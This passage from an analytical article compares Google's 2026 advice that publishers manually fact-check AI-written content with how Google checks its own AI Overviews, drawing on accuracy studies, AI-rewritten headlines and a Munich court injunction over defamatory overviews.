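The overlap is also less remarkable than it seems. An edit made on a random day in 2026, up to 2 December, would have had almost a one-in-four chance of coinciding with the rollout of a core, spam or Discover update that Google announced that year.

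The edit doesn't fit a spam update well either, because the new advice is about factual errors and accuracy isn't a criterion in the spam policies.

A looser connection is quite plausible. Google staff said in Barcelona that the amount of spam was growing, and the same increase in AI text could have led one team to release spam updates more often and another to write stricter advice. Even so, that wouldn't mean Google demoted anyone in September for failing to check facts.

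Later events don't settle the matter. Haynes had predicted a significant core update after the October edits, and Google released one on 10 November. *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) compares it to Panda and describes losses in templated sections of sites. This fits Haynes's prediction, but Google usually releases several core updates a year and hadn't released one since May, so another was likely anyway.

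The simplest evidence of a link would be a statement from Google, like the one it made about a different edit in June 2025. Internal documents showing the link would also be strong evidence.

Without either, researchers would need to choose their sites before an update begins. They could take several hundred sites of similar size and age, some with AI-written pages and some without, and check a sample of pages on each for factual errors. A week after the rollout ended, they would compare the changes in ranking with those from an ordinary period of the same length. If error-filled AI sites fell further than accurate AI sites with equally useful pages, that would suggest Google's systems had begun to penalise the kind of mistakes a manual check should catch. If AI sites fell no further than similar sites written by people, AI authorship would be an unlikely cause of the drop.

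## Does Google check its own AI answers in the same way?

No, Google asks publishers to have a person check every AI-written line before it goes online, but nobody reads an AI Overview or AI Mode answer before the searcher does. Google relies on automatic checks beforehand, and on quality raters and user feedback to improve the system. In a large test in spring 2026, the pages Google cited did not support about one in nine claims in AI Overviews.

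### The double-standard objection

Google's reason for the October advice applies to its own products too. Gemini, the model behind AI Overviews, also predicts likely words, although it writes from retrieved pages. Suppose Alder Kitchen follows the advice and checks its kettle page by hand. A shopper then asks Google about the guarantee, and the AI Overview wrongly gives it as five years, with a link to the shop's page. The shopper may blame the shop for the error.

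Google leaves the final check to the searcher. The small print under each AI overview reads "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses", according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. Google asks publishers to fact-check AI-generated content by hand, but no person at Google checks an overview before the searcher reads it.

Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that reviews media for families, makes part of this objection on behalf of children, criticising Google for leaving them to evaluate sources while they are still learning how. It concludes that the AI answers are not safe enough to be the default for children. In its 2026 survey, 75% of American teens and tweens used AI answers in search results. The data scientist David Bader worries more about scale than about the error rate. In The Deep View's *Why Google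 AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), he calls the errors "misinformation operating at industrial scale".

### How Google checks an answer

In November 2026, Google published Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a document on how it chooses links and checks answers. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes the steps for choosing links:

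1. Google's systems check that the ranked results are relevant to the query, and give the model snippets from those pages.
2. The model may also run related searches.
3. It writes the answer and cites pages that support it, which Google calls corroboration.
4. Google's systems choose which of the supporting links to display. They weigh relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources.

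The first step may explain some errors. If the model receives only a snippet about Alder Kitchen's guarantee, that snippet may leave out an exclusion further down the page.

Google's software then applies further checks before the answer appears. *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes several safeguards in use at the time. Google required stronger support from reliable sources for topics such as health and finance. It tried to withhold an overview when confidence in the answer was low or when the web had little good information. For AI Mode, it trained the model by rewarding statements that were likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supported. People rated the system's quality and deliberately tried to make it fail, but they did not approve each answer.

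In the same document, Google wrote that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" in the way other AI products might. It also acknowledged that AI Mode could misread a page, miss its context or confidently present something false.

When Google misrepresents a publisher's page, the marketing agency Stan Ventures recommends clicking the thumbs-down button under the overview and adding a short factual correction, or using the Report link if the answer is harmful or safety-related. But in its 2025 account Google describes feedback mainly as a way to improve whole groups of similar searches, which may not help a shop with one wrong answer. The technology site 9to5Google reported that in 2024, after AI Overviews had produced some absurd results, Google also referred to a process for removing answers that break its policies, though an answer that misstates a shop's guarantee would probably not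 qualify.

Site owners also have the newer, blunter option of leaving Google's generative AI features. By December 2026, Google had added to its guide that a site must be included in these features in Search Console before they can display it. Alder Kitchen could presumably leave, but it would lose its links in AI answers, and Google could still describe the kettle from other websites.

### How often the answers are wrong

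The *New York Times* asked the AI startup Oumi to test AI Overviews with the SimpleQA questions. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Oumi used its own AI to judge the answers.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used software to run 55,393 trending US search queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026, which produced 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into separate claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages.

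| Test | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oumi, October 2025 | Correct answers | 85% |
| | Correct answers that the links did not fully support | 37% |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Correct answers | 91% |
| | Correct answers that the links did not fully support | 56% |
| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | Claims that the cited pages supported | 89.0% |
| | Claims that a cited page contradicted, or on which cited pages conflicted | 4.1% |
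| | Claims that the retrieved text did not address | 7.0% |

In Oumi's results, Google's AI answers became more accurate, but the share that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from about 54% to 40%. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, asked how anyone could check a true answer that its links don't fully support. A reader who follows the advice to double-check often won't find confirmation on the linked pages.

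For example, Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but it opened on 11 May 1986. Of the overview's three links, one led to a Facebook post that didn't mention the date, one to a travel blog that was vague about it, and one to a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another case, the overview stated that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall of Fame's own list of members, which includes him.

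Google's spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The second point is fair, since the test consists of questions with short, fixed answers. The Decoder, a German technology news site, adds that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results. Still, in Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave wrong information 28% of the time without search, so Oumi's 9% for AI Overviews does not look unfairly harsh.

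The newspaper's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is less reliable. The newspaper applied the 9% error rate to all of Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year, but most searches may not produce an overview. Only 13.7% did in Xu's sample, which would reduce the estimate from about 51 million an hour to about 7 million. The lower figure is also rough, because about half of Xu's queries concerned sports and SimpleQA's questions are unusually hard.

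Xu and colleagues measured whether overviews matched their sources, not whether they were true. One overview said Artemis II orbits the Moon, but the page it cited said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The average overview contained about 13 claims, so roughly one claim was contradicted or disputed for every two overviews. Two people reviewed 100 of the software's verdicts and agreed with 98. The 7.0% figure is less certain than the 4.1% because the software could not read every cited page in full and skipped social media.

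The sites that AI Overviews cited were more credible on average than those in the ordinary first-page results (0.73 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the credibility of an overview's sources had almost no relationship to how faithfully it reported them. Google's ranking systems can find a good page that the model then misrepresents.

The study also found that, among sensitive subjects, overviews appeared for only 7.5% of political queries but for 26.6% of health queries, about twice the overall rate. Search Engine Journal reported on an investigation by *The Guardian* in which health experts said some medical overviews were misleading or wrong. Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the overviews linked to reputable sources. An investigation of selected examples can show that such errors happen, but not how common they are.

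An answer can also match its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship he had invented. A day later, Google's AI repeated the claim. Adriance answered that most such examples involve searches people wouldn't make. That is probably true of the hot dog search, but searches for a small company's name are also rare, and there may be only one page about the company.

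All these rates may already be out of date. Schwartz mentions that Google brought another model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, into Search in November 2026.

### AI-written headlines

Google has also used AI to replace publishers' headlines, starting in Discover. Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025) found titles there that were wrong, sensational or missing context. Google called the change a "small UI experiment". About a month later, Google was calling it a feature, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It's Testing Them In Search*.

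In March 2026 *The Verge* noticed that ordinary search results were showing headlines its staff had not written. Google confirmed a small test that covered news articles and other websites, according to 9to5Google's *Google Search test replaces headlines and website titles with AI*. Google said it wanted to find wording on the page that would make a useful, relevant title. But Jungco (2026), in *Google's AI Is Rewriting Headlines*, writes that some of the new headlines removed context or changed the meaning. A similar edit could shorten Alder Kitchen's "Why our steel kettle won't work on ceramic hobs" to "Steel kettle for ceramic hobs".

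Unlike Google's older title replacements, a headline written by a generative model may appear nowhere on the page. A publisher can therefore check every title and still have its name shown in search results above a headline that nobody there has read. Shelby Blackley of the sports site The Athletic told CJR (2026), a journalism magazine, "It feels almost like all control is being taken away." The published examples show that rewrites sometimes misled readers, but nobody has measured how often.

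### The Munich ruling

A German court has rejected the argument that readers can check AI answers for themselves. On 28 May 2026, the Munich I regional court granted an interim injunction to two publishing companies that AI Overviews had falsely linked to scams and subscription traps. It was the first German ruling to hold Google directly responsible for defamatory text in AI Overviews, according to PPC Land.

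The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) explains that the mistake began with a warning notice about another company. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) calls this kind of error entity conflation, in which each fact may be true of someone but the answer attaches it to the wrong name.

Google argued that it was just passing on other people's content. For two decades, German courts had held search engines liable only if they failed to act after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court found that this protection didn't apply because an overview combines and rewrites material into a new statement, which the court treated as Google's own. The court also noted that the cited pages did not support the accusations. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the accusations, according to PPC Land.

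Google said it would appeal. According to the trade magazine Security Management, the company said that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews were accurate and that they reflect information already on the web. The second claim is a weak defence in this case, since the accusation against these two companies was not in the sources.

The injunction protects two companies from particular claims and was not final when the court issued it, so it doesn't make Google liable for every wrong date. A Berlin regional court also ruled on AI Overviews within days of the injunction. The facts were different, but *KI Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm SKW Schwarz, describes the central question in both cases as when a platform must treat an AI feature's output as its own statement.

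### Are the two situations alike?

Google has a good practical reason not to check each answer by hand. Common Sense Media estimates that Google handles 14 billion queries a day. If 13.7% of them produced an overview with 13 claims, and people checked 25 claims an hour, as in Jain's experiment, the work would take more than 120 million full-time employees. The true number could be several times higher or lower without changing the conclusion. Google may also generate a new answer each time someone repeats a query, so approving one version wouldn't ensure that the next one was accurate.

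Google's October advice makes no exception for publishers with too many pages to check. A shop that can't check 200,000 AI-written fields can publish fewer of them, and Google could likewise show fewer AI overviews, since it already withholds some. It could also have experts approve and store answers to the most common medical questions, which would be far less work than checking every answer.

Authorship is less clear for an overview than for a web page. Alder Kitchen's name is on its kettle page, so customers know whom to complain to. An overview appears on Google's site with links to other publishers, so a reader may reasonably think the shop promised a five-year guarantee. Xu and colleagues suggest that many people may not realise AI wrote the text.

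The shop can correct its own page in minutes, but it can't edit the overview. It may also have less chance to correct a misinformed reader, because fewer people visit the page. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. They also found display advertising on at least half of the pages that overviews cited, so many publishers lose advertising income when they lose visits.

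A publisher can lose customers over its mistakes, which gives it a reason to pay for checking. When an overview is wrong, most of the immediate harm falls on the reader and whoever the overview misdescribes. If higher courts uphold rulings like Munich's, Google would bear some of the consequences.

The objection therefore gives little reason for Google to read every answer, but it is a strong complaint about who has to deal with the errors. Google could address much of the objection without manual checks by regularly publishing error rates for its AI answers and telling publishers whether it has corrected the mistakes they report.
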